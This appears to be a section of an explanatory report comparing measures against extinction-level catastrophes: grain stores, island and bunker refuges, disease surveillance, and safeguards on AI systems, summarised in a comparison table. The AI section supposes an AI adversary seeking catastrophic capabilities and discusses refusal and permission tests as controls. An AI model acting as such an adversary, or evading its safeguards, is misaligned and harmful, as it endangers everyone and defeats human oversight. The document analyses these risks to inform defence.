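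Preventing extinction requires much less food than preventing famine. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum in the study by Xia's team, 5,000 people need about 1,000 tonnes of grain a year. The world's 8.2 billion people would need about 1.6 billion tonnes, nearly twice what is usually in storage worldwide. A few well-placed stores could therefore substantially improve humanity's chance of surviving, though they would do almost nothing for the billions who would starve.

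As of late 2026, these foods exist mostly in studies and small businesses. A Finnish company opened a factory in 2024 that makes protein from hydrogen-fed bacteria, but its planned output is only about 160 tonnes a year. Many countries store grain, but usually to cover a bad harvest or a rise in prices rather than years of darkness.

### Islands and other refuges

A refuge is a place where people could survive a global catastrophe that killed nearly everyone else. Islands that can close their borders and feed themselves are natural refuges. The quarantines of 1918 are the best evidence that islands can keep a disease out, and the famine models suggest that some, such as New Zealand, would also keep producing food after a nuclear war. Refuges are therefore one of the few measures that work against two of RAND's threats. They would help much less against deliberate warming, because a shelter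 would have to keep its occupants alive for centuries.

Researchers disagree about whether to build artificial refuges as well. In 2015, the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges that would be isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed, so that nobody would have to reach them after a disaster began. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, argued the same year that such refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection.

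The disagreement between Beckstead and Jebari depends on how often a refuge would survive when every other isolated community had died. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that no existing community survives a global catastrophe. A refuge that survived in half of those cases would halve the chance of extinction, e, to 2.5 percent. A refuge that survived in only a twentieth of them, because whatever killed the islanders usually killed its occupants too, would lower e only to 4.75 percent. Beckstead's argument is strongest for a single threat such as a pandemic, from which remote islands are already fairly safe. Jebari has a better case when threats are combined, because an island might avoid the disease and then lose its harvest, while a refuge with several years of food could survive both.

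Several refuges of different kinds would be safer than one large one, particularly against an adversary that might anticipate where people would go. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention settlements on other planets as a possible future protection against disasters that reach the whole Earth, though they note that some scholars expect expansion into space to create new dangers.

No government is known to maintain a refuge meant for repopulating the Earth. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, but it designed them for war and fairly short stays. Islands could next take fairly ordinary steps, such as planning how to close their borders and farm without imported fuel. These plans would also be useful in lesser emergencies, so they are easier to justify than a bunker.

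### Safeguards on AI systems

If the adversary is an AI, safeguards on AI systems cover every combination it might attempt. The AI would need all four capabilities on RAND's list, so a safeguard that reliably denied it any one of them would be enough to stop it. Safeguards can also stop people from using AI to help with an attack, but they don't help against an adversary that doesn't use AI.

Safeguards inside an AI therefore cover an unusually wide range of threats, but there is little evidence that they work. Developers can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions, and these tests have led to improvements. But nobody has tested a safeguard against an AI with all four capabilities, because no such system is known to exist. Barriers outside the AI, such as distance and food stores, do not depend on how it behaves, so they usefully complement the safeguards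 inside it.

Vermeer argues in Scientific American against shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people value AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He thinks even people who doubt the danger should support safety research, because the same practices reduce smaller, more certain harms. That is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't establish how much would be enough.

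Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a California law with similar aims took effect in January 2026. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which bears directly on RAND's nuclear scenario. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. Neither statement is enforceable, but the earlier one does specify what should not happen.

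### Measures and threats compared

The table shows only direct protection. It rates each threat separately, so it leaves out the case in which one catastrophe disables a protection against the next.

| Measure | Main layer | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Deliberate warming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller arsenals | Response | Yes | No | No | Fairly good, though the amount of soot is disputed |
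| Limits on potent gases, with monitoring | Prevention and response | No | No | Yes | Good for ordinary producers, limited for an adversary |
| Disease surveillance | Response | Partly, against infections afterwards | Yes | No | Good for natural outbreaks |
| Screening of DNA orders | Prevention | No | Engineered pathogens only | No | Indirect |
| Resilient food | Resilience | Yes | Partly, if trade and farming fail | Very little | Mostly models and small-scale production |
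| Islands and other refuges | Resilience | Yes | Yes | Very little | Good for past quarantines, untested for extinction threats |
| AI safeguards | Prevention | If AI is involved | If AI is involved | If AI is involved | Tests on current systems only |
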